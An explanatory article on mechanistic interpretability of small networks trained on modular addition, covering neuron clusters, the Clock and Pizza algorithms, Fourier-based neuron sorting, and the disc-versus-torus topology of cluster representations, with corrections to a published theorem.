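# Clusters of neurons as units of representation: the shape and topology of what trained networks learn

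## Why clusters of neurons are studied as one object

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, how the network arrives at its answers. Much of this research examines one neuron at a time. In the study of neuron clusters, a researcher instead gathers all the neurons in one layer that together encode one learned representation, records their joint activity on every possible input, and treats the record as a single geometric object whose shape can be measured. The method is most developed for small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, used it to claim that two kinds of network thought to have different solutions, known as the Clock and the Pizza, share one algorithm and one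 geometry.

### The parts of a network

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a learned constant called the bias. The sum is the neuron's preactivation. A nonlinear function converts the preactivation into the neuron's output, called its activation. In the modular-addition networks, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the inputs 3 and 1 give a preactivation and activation of 5.5, while the inputs 1 and 4 give a preactivation of −1.5 and an activation of 0.

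Neurons that receive the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a stack of layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Without a nonlinear step between layers, a stack of any depth would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The ReLU, though simple, provides that step.

The network represents each whole number or word it receives as an embedding. This is a vector, or list of numbers, that the network learns for each possible input. Its final outputs are logits, one score for each possible answer, and it gives the answer with the highest score. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have an attention mechanism before the MLP. This mechanism mixes the vectors at different positions of the input, in proportions that it normally computes from those vectors.

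### What a single neuron leaves out

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Their best-known example is a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges at one orientation. As a picture is rotated, one detector's response gradually fades and the detector for the next orientation begins to respond. Together, the detectors cover the full 360 degrees. Studying one of these neurons shows that the network detects curves at a certain orientation, but it takes the whole family to show that the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity that returns to its start after a full turn.

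A single neuron can also be hard to interpret because it takes part in several representations. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no common feature to explain it. They call such neurons polysemantic. In another part of the network, a clean car detector feeds a layer that spreads the car representation across many neurons that mainly detect dogs.

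Both difficulties get worse when researchers compare networks. Training starts from random weights, and the random seed that sets them also influences what each neuron ends up doing. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how often individual neurons recur across networks. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through five copies of the language model GPT2 trained from different random seeds, and looked for each neuron's best-correlated partner in every other copy. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation available after a random rotation of the other copy's neurons. In the medium-sized GPT2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. In the small one, 4.16% did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a choice, but under any similar cut-off most neurons in one copy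 lack a close counterpart in another.

The copies can represent the same thing even when matching them neuron by neuron gives a mediocre fit. Suppose one network stores an angle θ in two neurons whose preactivations are cos θ and sin θ, and a second network, trained from another seed, uses cos(θ + 45°) and sin(θ + 45°). Over evenly spaced angles, no neuron in the first network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the second. But plotting each network's two preactivations against each other gives the same circle, with the second rotated by 45 degrees relative to the first.

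In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks converge on individually similar features, or whether subsets of features span similar low-dimensional spaces even where the individual features differ. They devised separate techniques for matching neurons one to one, one to many, and many to many. Gurnee and colleagues reviewed the literature that followed, mostly on vision models, and found mixed conclusions. One was that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but with different basis vectors, or axes.

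One response is to give up neurons as the unit and search for better directions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites work in which a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns new features from the activations, and these features match across models better than polysemantic neurons do. The cluster method still uses neurons but analyzes them in groups.

In a cluster of 100 neurons, each input produces 100 preactivations, which are the coordinates of one point in a space with 100 axes. All the inputs together produce a point cloud. A single neuron supplies one coordinate of each point, so studying it alone shows only the cloud's projection onto one axis, which loses information. For example, a circle projected onto a line becomes a line segment, and the hole in the middle disappears. A whole layer usually holds several representations at once, so its cloud mixes them. The cluster therefore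 includes every neuron that serves one representation and as few others as possible.

A comparison of shapes deliberately ignores which neuron carries which coordinate, so it can miss differences that affect the network's computation. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the axes are not interchangeable, and two clouds of identical shape may still pass through the ReLU differently.

### Modular addition

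(a + b) mod n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. For example, 5 + 9 = 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2, so (5 + 9) mod 12 = 2. Similarly, on a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at five o'clock and lasts nine hours ends at two.

The numbers 0 to n − 1 with this operation form the cyclic group of order n. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. The rule must satisfy a few axioms, for example that every combination can be undone. Below, "group" always has this algebraic meaning, and "cluster" means a collection of neurons that belong together.

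The task suits interpretability research for three reasons. A single layer of weighted sums can't solve it, so the network has to learn something worth explaining. The set of possible questions is small enough that a researcher can record the network's response to every one. With n = 59, the value in the main experiments, there are 59² = 3,481 pairs. The correct answer also has a natural geometry. If the numbers 0 to 11 are placed around a circle, 30° apart, addition modulo 12 becomes rotation. For example, 5 sits at 150° and 9 at 270°. These angles sum to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

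Trained networks often find this circle for themselves, though with a twist. They may step around it in larger strides. A whole number f, the frequency, says how many times the circle goes round as the input runs from 0 to n − 1, and it puts the input a at

E(a) = (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)).

With n = 12 and f = 5, the stride is 150 degrees, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 land at 0°, 150°, 300° and 90°. Each of the twelve numbers still has its own position. When n is a prime such as 59, this holds for every frequency from 1 to 58. A network typically learns several frequencies at once and represents each on a separate circle. Circles are common but not inevitable. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also describes trained networks whose embeddings formed lines or more tangled curves, and these networks used neither the clock nor the pizza solution.

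### Four architectures

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare four designs. Each looks up a and b in the same learned table, which gives every number a 128-value embedding, and ends in an MLP with ReLU neurons. The designs differ in what happens between the table and the MLP.

Neither MLP-Add nor MLP-Concat has attention. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings entry by entry and passes the 128 sums to the MLP. This discards the order of a and b immediately, which does no harm because a + b equals b + a. MLP-Concat places the embeddings side by side, so the MLP receives 256 values and can apply different weights to a and b.

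The other two are transformers with an attention layer before the MLP. Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention matrix M, the table of mixing proportions, with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is the all-ones matrix and α is the attention rate. At α = 1, called Attention 1.0, the network has ordinary learned attention, whose proportions depend on the inputs. At α = 0, called Attention 0.0, only J remains, so the proportions are the same for every input. Constant attention amounts to adding the two vectors and applying a linear map, so Attention 0.0 is closely related to MLP-Add. The two differ slightly because a transformer also carries the vector at the current position around the attention layer and adds it back in afterwards.

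### The Clock and the Pizza

The names refer to two accounts of how a network combines a pair of points on a circle. The formulas use u = 2πfa/n for the angle of a and v = 2πfb/n for the angle of b.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with learned attention and described what they called the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Zhong and colleagues renamed it the Clock. After the attention layer, a Clock holds the angle of the sum:

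Clock: (cos(u + v), sin(u + v)).

For 5 + 9 mod 12 with f = 1, this is the point at 60° on the rim of the circle. Every other pair with the answer 2 goes to the same point. To compute it, the network needs trigonometric identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v, which multiply a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Weighted sums cannot produce such products, but learned attention can because it multiplies vectors by proportions that depend on the input.

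A Pizza makes do with addition. It holds the vector sum of the two circle points:

Pizza: (cos u + cos v, sin u + sin v).

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write the sum, while Zhong and colleagues write the average, which is half as long but has the same direction. By a standard trigonometric identity, the sum equals 2 cos((u − v)/2) times the vector (cos((u + v)/2), sin((u + v)/2)). Its direction therefore depends on half the angle of a + b, and its length depends on how far apart a and b lie on the circle.

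On the twelve-hour face, adding the vectors for 1 and 1 gives a vector of length 2 pointing at 30°. The pair 0 and 2 has the same answer, and its vector points in the same direction with length 1.73. The pair 5 and 9 also has the answer 2, but its vector has length 1 and points the opposite way, at 210°. The vectors for all pairs whose answer is 2 lie on one straight line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite wedges, which are the pizza slices. To read off the answer, the network has to treat the two ends of a line alike and double the vector's angle, which is half the answer's angle. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons easily computes an absolute value.

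The scheme can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers, because the vectors in each pair cancel. When n = 12, for example, the pairs 4 and 10 and 5 and 11 both land on the centre of the circle, although their answers are 2 and 4. With an odd n such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but near-opposite pairs still give short vectors that are easy to confuse. Using several frequencies together mostly fixes this, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

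The weakness also shows in the logits. For a candidate answer c with angle w = 2πfc/n, a Clock produces the score cos(u + v − w). A Pizza produces roughly the same score multiplied by |cos((u − v)/2)|, so its confidence in the right answer drops as the angles u and v move apart. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence, along with a test of how symmetrically the logits respond to changes in the two embeddings, to conclude that constant attention favours the Pizza and learned attention favours the Clock.

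### Why the difference mattered

Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims, one of which was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that carries out one part of a network's computation. The claim is now known as the universality hypothesis, and it is usually stated more narrowly to say that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal solutions.

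Much of how researchers should direct their effort depends on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Taking a circuit apart by hand is slow, and the explanation is far more useful if it also applies to other networks. Olah and colleagues imagined that, if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and recognise its entries in model after model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that if circuits differ completely between models, it makes little sense to put much work into their low-level details, and developing automated tools that monitor higher-level representations is a better use of effort.

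Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can resemble one another. Functional universality means that networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. Algorithmic universality means that they reach those outputs by the same steps. Representational universality means that their internal representations contain the same information, and implementation universality means that individual parts, down to single neurons, specialise in the same way. Clock and Pizza networks both learn to add correctly, so they show functional universality. Zhong and colleagues had produced evidence against algorithmic universality in unusually well controlled conditions. With the same task and a fixed training set, a modest change to the network's attention or width switched it from one algorithm to the other.

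Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, describe this finding as influential because it suggested fundamental limits for interpretability. If tiny networks diverge on so simple a task, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding them could become combinatorially hard. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the universality hypothesis by extending the analysis of modular addition to other groups, and Gurnee and colleagues cite the outcome as mixed evidence. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* and wrote that universality "appeared untenable".

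That judgement is stronger than the Clock and the Pizza alone would support. One counterexample disproves the claim that similar networks always find the same algorithm, but it leaves room for what Olah and colleagues call in-between worlds, where some lessons transfer and others do not. Likewise, showing that Clock and Pizza networks agree after all would remove a counterexample without establishing universality for larger models, where the evidence is still divided. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compared language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on a numerical comparison task, and found a consistent circuit across the Qwen family but qualitatively different ones in other families.

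### Shapes and their holes

The Clock and Pizza formulas produce point clouds with different shapes. With n = 59, the Clock formula maps the 3,481 input pairs to just 59 points, evenly spaced around a circle. The Pizza formula maps pairs that differ only in the order of a and b to the same point, giving 1,770 distinct points spread across the inside of a disc.

Circles and discs are simple examples of manifolds. Informally, a manifold is a shape that looks like a piece of ordinary line, plane or space up close, even if the whole shape bends or closes up on itself. The Earth's surface is a manifold because it looks flat to someone standing on it, even though the whole surface is a sphere. Locating a point on a manifold can take far fewer coordinates than locating a point in the space around it. If one angle determines the preactivations of all 100 neurons in a cluster, the cluster's cloud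 lies on a curve in a 100-dimensional space. The curve or surface that contains a cluster's cloud is its representation manifold.

Topology studies those properties of a shape that survive any amount of stretching and bending, as long as nobody tears it or glues parts together. Betti numbers record some of them. The first, β₀, counts the connected pieces. The second, β₁, counts loops, in the sense of independent closed paths that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the shape. The third, β₂, counts voids, meaning hollow spaces that a surface encloses on all sides. Four shapes recur in the study of modular addition:

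| Shape | β₀ (pieces) | β₁ (loops) | β₂ (voids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (filled) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Annulus (a disc with a round hole) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Any closed path on a disc can shrink to a point, so a disc has no loops. A torus has two, one the long way around the ring and one around the tube, and its surface encloses the hollow inside the tube. A circle and an annulus have the same three Betti numbers, because an annulus is a thickened circle, so distinguishing them requires measuring the width of the band.

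The torus arises in MLP-Concat, where the network keeps the two circle points as separate coordinates and so holds four numbers, (cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v). The two angles vary independently, and each returns to its start after a full turn, so these points form a torus in four dimensions. The possible answers form a single circle, so any network that starts from circular embeddings and solves the task must somewhere turn the torus into a circle.

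A cluster in the first layer of the MLP is a good place to observe the shape. Its preactivations are weighted sums of the outputs of earlier parts of the network. If enough neurons weight those outputs differently, the sums can rotate, stretch or shift the incoming shape but cannot open or close a hole. A pure Clock should therefore produce a cluster with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), and a pure Pizza one with (1, 0, 0). Strictly speaking, a recorded cloud is 59 or 1,770 separate dots with no loops, so researchers count its holes using persistent homology, which keeps the holes that last over a wide range of distance scales.

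## Sorting a network's neurons into clusters

Researchers must decide which neurons belong to a cluster before they can measure its shape. For modular addition, they sort neurons by frequency. The activations of most first-layer neurons rise and fall periodically as the inputs a and b change, and neurons with the same frequency go into one cluster.

### The procedure

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues sort the neurons of a layer in five steps:

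1. Run the network on all n² input pairs. For each neuron, write the preactivations into an n × n table, with a row for each a and a column for each b.
2. Take the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform of each table.
3. Read off the frequency that contributes most. This is the neuron's key frequency.
4. Pool all the neurons that have the same key frequency.
5. Flatten each neuron's table into one column of n² numbers, and set the cluster's columns side by side.

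With n = 59, this gives a matrix with 3,481 rows, which are the points of the cluster's point cloud.

The Fourier transform in step 2 rewrites a table as a sum of waves of the form cos(2π(ja + kb)/n + phase), where j and k are whole numbers, and gives the strength of each wave. A wave of frequency f appears at (j, k) = (f, 0) if it depends on a alone, at (0, f) if it depends on b alone, and at (f, f) if it depends on a + b. All three have frequency f, so they indicate the same cluster. At whole-number inputs, a wave of frequency f takes the same values as a wave of frequency n − f with the sign of its phase reversed, so for n = 59 there are only 29 distinct frequencies to sort by. McCracken and colleagues note that earlier studies of networks with learned embeddings found only three to seven frequencies per network, so hundreds of neurons fall into a few clusters.

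Neurons that share a frequency in their response to the input can also share a role in the output. Nanda and colleagues had already found such a cluster in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where they sorted the neurons of a transformer trained with n = 113. The cluster had 44 neurons of frequency 14. Their combined weights to the logits, read across the 113 possible answers, also formed waves of frequency 14, with only negligible traces of other frequencies.

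### The simple neuron

A simple neuron is one whose preactivation is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency:

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φL) + cos(2πfb/n + φR).

All simple neurons in a cluster share the frequency f, but each has its own phases φL and φR. The phases set the values of a and b at which the neuron's two waves peak, and together they determine the cluster's shape. McCracken and colleagues also require the neuron's output weight to each possible answer c to be a positive constant times cos(2πfc/n + φL + φR). As a result, a neuron whose waves peak at a = 5 and b = 9 adds most to the score of the answer 14.

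This form follows almost directly from circular embeddings. Suppose a neuron receives a as a point on a circle, (cos u, sin u), and gives the two coordinates weights p and q. The weighted sum p cos u + q sin u equals a single cosine, R cos(u + φ), whose height R is √(p² + q²) and whose phase φ depends on the weights. The same holds for b. The definition of a simple neuron fixes both heights at 1 to keep the mathematics short, although McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that a general model has to include them.

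In MLP-Add, MLP-Concat and Attention 0.0, no step before the first ReLU multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Every first-layer preactivation in these networks is therefore a function of a plus a function of b, whatever the network learns. The experiments need to test whether each function is a single wave or a blend of several frequencies. Attention 1.0 can multiply such numbers, so the experiments on it also need to look for terms that depend on both a and b.

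### How well the model fits

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple neuron model on MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side, and on transformers with either constant or learned attention. They measured the fit with R², the share of a neuron's variation across all inputs that the fitted waves account for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

In one experiment, they trained 500 networks of each architecture on n = 59, with one hidden layer of 512 to 16,384 neurons. They kept only networks with practically perfect accuracy and dropped "dead" neurons, whose preactivation never reached 0.01 on any input. They then fitted each remaining neuron with one sine wave, and again with a sum of two sines of different frequencies. In the narrower networks, some neurons had a weak secondary frequency, so the second sine improved the fit. As the layer grew wider, the secondary frequencies faded and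 the single sine became a better approximation.

In a second experiment, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. They used ten learning rates and many strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with ten random seeds for every combination. They report a very high R² for the first layer at every depth.

They also replaced the neurons with their fitted waves and measured the network's accuracy again. Across a large part of the grid of settings, all ten networks for each combination still reached 100%. This is better evidence than R² alone, because the small remainder that the waves don't explain could in principle carry an important part of the computation. But accuracy only measures whether the right answer still has the highest score, so a replacement can reduce that answer's lead over the others without lowering accuracy.

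The model also fits the networks that started the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues downloaded one trained network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted a neuron from each beside one from an MLP. After they adjusted for frequency, all three neurons showed the same wave.

### First-order or second-order waves

A first-order wave depends on a alone or on b alone. The Clock needs second-order terms, which multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Trigonometric identities turn these products into waves in a + b and a − b.

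Nanda and colleagues found second-order terms in their transformer's only MLP layer. They fitted each of the layer's 512 neurons with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which allows products of two waves as well as single waves. For 433 neurons (84.6%), the polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the loss, the error that training minimises, by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

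The first-order fits conflict less with this result than Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest. They present the fits as a contradiction, and they state in a workshop abstract that the earlier work reported second-order fits for all neurons. Nanda and colleagues made that claim about most neurons, not all. They also fitted the activations, after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the preactivations, before it.

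The difference matters because the ReLU itself creates second-order terms. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. If x is the simple neuron cos u + cos v, where v is the angle of b, the first half keeps the first-order waves. The absolute value expands into new ones:

|cos u + cos v| ≈ 0.81 + 0.54 cos(u + v) + 0.54 cos(u − v) + smaller terms.

For a simple neuron with no bias, first-order waves explain about three quarters of the variance after the ReLU, and adding the second-order terms raises this above 95%. A neuron that is purely first-order before the ReLU would therefore easily pass Nanda and colleagues' 85% threshold, so their fits are not evidence against the simple neuron model.

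Another of their tests is consistent with it. When they kept only the waves in a + b in each neuron's activation, the loss fell by 77%. The output evidently relies on these second-order waves, and the rest of the activation acts as noise. In the simple neuron model, the ReLU produces the second-order waves from first-order ones.

### Attention as a weak nonlinearity

Researchers still disagree about what happens before the ReLU. Nanda and colleagues found that attention did some of the multiplying. Their transformer had four attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel. Two heads approximately computed second-order polynomials of a single frequency, and the other two mainly enlarged the embeddings.

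Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found traces of the same thing in Attention 1.0. Some of its first-layer neurons have a wave in a + b in addition to their two first-order waves, all at the same frequency. To see the effect across a cluster, they summed its neurons' activation tables. In every architecture except MLP-Concat, the summed activation was concentrated along the diagonal a = b. Only Attention 1.0 also had faint patches away from the diagonal, which they attributed to a few neurons with the extra wave.

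They conclude that the network uses attention as a weak nonlinear layer, too weak to turn all of a cluster's neurons into second-order ones. The traces support the claim that attention multiplies only a little in these networks. It is harder to tell why, since attention may stay mostly linear simply because the ReLU that follows can provide the needed nonlinearity.

*Assign and Add* (2026) reports a related result for a transformer that learned modular addition with both constants and variables. The researchers isolated a subnetwork that applies one fixed linear map to a and b, adds the results and passes the sum to the second-layer MLP. It answered 99.94% of all pairs of constants correctly, almost as well as the full model. This calculation uses no input-dependent proportions, so in this network the MLP can supply nearly all the nonlinearity that the addition needs. The attention pattern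 still finds the right numbers in the sequence.

### Making clusters of different frequency comparable

A wave of frequency 17 looks very different from a wave of frequency 1 when plotted against a = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With n = 59 and phase 0, the first four values of the frequency-17 wave are 1, −0.24, −0.89 and 0.66, because the angle increases by about 104 degrees each time a increases by 1. McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by relabelling the inputs, which they call remapping.

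Remapping uses the modular inverse of f, the number d for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 after division by n. For f = 17 and n = 59, the inverse is d = 7, since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. If h(a) is the neuron's original wave, the remapped wave g reads it at 7a instead of a:

g(a) = h(7a) = cos(2π × 119a/59) = cos(2πa/59).

The last step subtracts two full turns for every unit of a, which leaves the cosine unchanged. The first four values are now 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, the start of a single slow wave. The calculation would not change a nonzero phase, so researchers can compare phases across clusters once every cluster has frequency 1.

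The relabelling is valid because it preserves addition. Multiplying both inputs by 7 also multiplies their sum by 7, so pairs that shared an answer still share one after remapping. When f and n have a common factor, f has no inverse, so the definition first divides both by their greatest common divisor. For example, a wave of frequency 11 with n = 66 repeats every six steps. The neuron responds identically to inputs that differ by a multiple of six, and the remapped wave runs once around a circle of six positions.

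McCracken and colleagues' formal definition of the relabelling appears to be reversed. It sets g(x) = h(d⁻¹x), but the inverse of d is f itself, so for a neuron with frequency 17 the formula evaluates the neuron at 17x and multiplies its frequency by 17. That gives 17² = 289, which leaves a remainder of 53 after division by 59, equivalent to frequency 6. The correct formula is g(x) = h(dx). The remapped neurons in their plots do have frequency 1, so the error seems to be confined to the printed definition.

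Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write the same step as (a, b) ↦ (ad, bd). This is correct if it means reading the neuron's value at (ad, bd). Moving the value recorded at (a, b) to (ad, bd) would instead give frequency f² again. To move values correctly, one has to multiply positions by f.

### Where the sorting breaks down

The procedure assigns each neuron the frequency with the largest Fourier value, so even neurons with no clear key frequency get one. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, 79 of the 512 neurons fell short of the 85% threshold, and they left these neurons out of their clusters.

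McCracken and colleagues describe "fine-tuning neurons", which combine several frequencies that are all multiples of one number. In an MLP trained with n = 91, for instance, some neurons had peaks at 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, from strongest to weakest. Sorting by the largest peak mistakenly groups these neurons under frequency 42 and ignores the other five.

McCracken and colleagues found fine-tuning neurons in about a quarter of training runs across 100,000 random seeds, using a counting rule they call approximate. In the one network where they tested removing these neurons, the neurons formed two clusters of four. Deleting a whole cluster barely changed the accuracy, so putting such neurons in the wrong cluster may do little harm to an account of how the network finds its answers. It could still distort a measurement of shape, because even one column with the wrong waves adds directions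 to the cluster's point cloud.

Neurons with the same frequency can also differ in form. In Attention 1.0, a first-layer cluster can contain both simple neurons and neurons with the extra wave in a + b. They belong in the same cluster because they share a frequency, but the simple neuron formula describes only some of them. The Fourier table that gives the frequency can also distinguish the two kinds. A simple neuron has its strength at (f, 0) and (0, f), and any strength at (f, f) indicates a second-order term.

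Deeper layers mix the terms much more. In MLPs with up to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons of every layer with sums of first-order waves and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers this worked only for the first layer. Neurons in later layers could be first-order, second-order or a combination of both, so their fits needed waves in a, b and a + b, summed over all the frequencies found in layer 1. Assigning a neuron with several strong frequencies to a single cluster discards part of what it computes.

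The proportions depend on training. In transformers with two hidden layers, first-order waves alone were the best fit for almost every neuron in the second layer, but only in a small part of the grid of settings.

The most serious limit is that a researcher has to know the task's natural waves beforehand. The Fourier transform finds waves in modular addition because it takes the inputs in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, and addition moves along that order in equal steps, but multiplication doesn't. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer trained on modular multiplication whose waves run over the discrete logarithms of the inputs.

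A discrete logarithm is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to get a given number. Modulo 7, with base 3, the logarithm of 2 is 2, because 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2, and the logarithm of 6 is 3, because 3³ = 27 leaves a remainder of 6. Adding these logarithms gives 5, and 3⁵ = 243 leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the network can use the same circles as before.

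A neuron that follows a clean wave over the logarithms of the inputs looks irregular when the inputs are in numerical order. For the inputs 1 to 6, a wave of frequency 1 over the logarithms takes the values 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. A Fourier transform over the inputs in that order would spread the neuron's strength across several frequencies, so the sorting could fail even though the network is orderly. Other algebraic operations need different kinds of waves.

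Sorting neurons is harder in ordinary language models, because researchers don't know in advance which waves to look for. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) studied how the language model GPT-J adds two whole numbers, a and b. The researchers picked out 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the model's neurons, that were enough for it to complete 80% of the addition prompts. They fitted each neuron's preactivation with linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b. The waves had periods fixed beforehand at 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit numbers written in decimal digits.

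When the researchers replaced the real preactivations with the fitted values, with all other neurons held at their average, they recovered roughly 75% of the performance that the real values gave. The missing quarter could come from periods that were not on the list, or from neurons that do not respond in waves.

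## The shape of a cluster in the first layer

The simple neurons in a cluster share one frequency and differ only in their phases, with φL for the input a and φR for the input b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove a theorem relating these phases to the shape of the cluster's point cloud. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the cloud lies on a vector-addition disc, the shape of the Pizza. Otherwise it lies on a torus. The proof uses little more than the formula for the cosine of a sum. The theorem's printed conditions need correction, and real clusters can fall between the two shapes.

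### Factoring the preactivations

With u and v for the angles of a and b, as before, the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y separates the inputs from the phases in a simple neuron's preactivation:

cos(u + φL) + cos(v + φR) = cos u cos φL − sin u sin φL + cos v cos φR − sin v sin φR.

For each input pair, every neuron in the cluster takes a weighted sum of the same four numbers, cos u, sin u, cos v and sin v, using its own weights. The cluster's matrix X, with one row per input pair and one column per neuron, is therefore a product VW. Each row of V is (cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v), and each column of W is (cos φL, −sin φL, cos φR, −sin φR). The cloud of a 100-neuron cluster thus fits inside a four-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional space.

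When both phases of a neuron equal φ, the four terms pair up:

(cos u + cos v) cos φ − (sin u + sin v) sin φ.

An input pair's two coordinates on the Pizza disc are enough to compute the preactivation of any neuron in the cluster. For example, with n = 12, f = 1 and φ = 30°, the neuron's preactivation for the pair 1 and 2 is cos 60° + cos 90° = 0.5. The pair's disc coordinates are (1.366, 1.366), and 1.366 × cos 30° − 1.366 × sin 30° is also 0.5.

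So far this shows only that the cloud fits in four or two dimensions. Whether it fills them depends on the rank of X, the number of its linearly independent columns. Over the full set of input pairs, the four columns of V are perpendicular and equally long. For example, the products cos u cos v sum to zero because cosines at evenly spaced angles cancel. Multiplying by V therefore preserves rank, so X has the same rank as W.

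If each neuron's two phases are equal, two neurons give W rank 2 unless their phases coincide or differ by exactly 180°. If each neuron's two phases are unequal, each of the first four neurons adds a dimension unless its phases satisfy a particular equation. The phase pairs that satisfy this equation form a curve in the square of all possible pairs. A curve has no area, so a neuron whose phases are drawn from a continuous distribution over the square has probability zero of landing on it. Once W has rank 4, it can stretch and skew the torus but can't flatten it or glue parts of it together.

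### What the projection discards

The disc is a linear projection of the torus. The map

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ↦ (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄)

adds the two circle points E(a) and E(b), which the torus keeps apart. It merges the pairs (a, b) and (b, a), which is harmless.

The projection also discards the difference E(a) − E(b), which has length 2|sin((u − v)/2)| and is therefore long where the sum is short. The pairs 4 and 10 (answer 2) and 5 and 11 (answer 4) both map to the centre of the twelve-hour disc, but their differences have the maximum length of 2 and point at 120° and 150°. The difference lies on the line through 120° for every pair with the answer 2, and on the line through 150° for every pair with the answer 4. A network that keeps the torus can therefore compute the answer from the difference where the sum does not determine it.

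The torus is thus the better representation for this task, though it needs two more dimensions. All its points lie √2 from the origin, while the disc's points lie at distances from 0 to 2. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see the same contrast in trained networks. MLP-Concat's cloud has no points near the origin, and its cluster responds about equally to all inputs. In the other three architectures, the cluster barely responds to pairs near the centre of the disc.

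### Repairing the theorem

The theorem requires at least two neurons. That is enough for the disc, but a matrix with two or three columns cannot have rank 4, so the torus requires at least four. The error doesn't matter in practice, because the networks in these experiments have hundreds of neurons divided among a few clusters.

The condition on the phases has a more serious flaw. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume that φL and φR have the same distribution, and that the support of their joint distribution (roughly, the region where phase pairs can fall) has positive Lebesgue measure, meaning that it covers some area in the square of phase pairs. In the disc case the two phases are equal, so all the pairs lie on the square's diagonal, which has no area, and the theorem's condition can never be satisfied.

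The theorem's name for the torus case, "phase independence", is misleading. The case is introduced with the word "otherwise", so it covers every relation between the phases except equality. W would still have rank 4 if φR were always twice φL, even though the phases would then be completely dependent. Unequal phases don't guarantee rank 4 either. If φR were φL + 90° in every neuron, the cloud would be a disc again, with b's circle turned by 90° before the addition. The area condition excludes this exception only because it excludes all discs.

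The proof also assumes that the phases are uniformly distributed, although the theorem does not state this assumption or require it. A correct version assumes that each neuron's phases are independent of the other neurons' phases. If φL = φR = φ, where φ has a continuous distribution, then two or more neurons give rank 2 and the disc. If the pair (φL, φR) has a probability density over the square, then four or more neurons give rank 4 and the torus.

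The wording seems not to have changed in peer review. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a short version of the work by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The full paper, by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, appeared at another, ICLR, in 2026 and kept the preprint's claim that the two attention architectures implement the same algorithm. According to an apparently machine-written summary of the ICLR version on the website Paper Notes, the theorem still requires two neurons and a support of positive measure.

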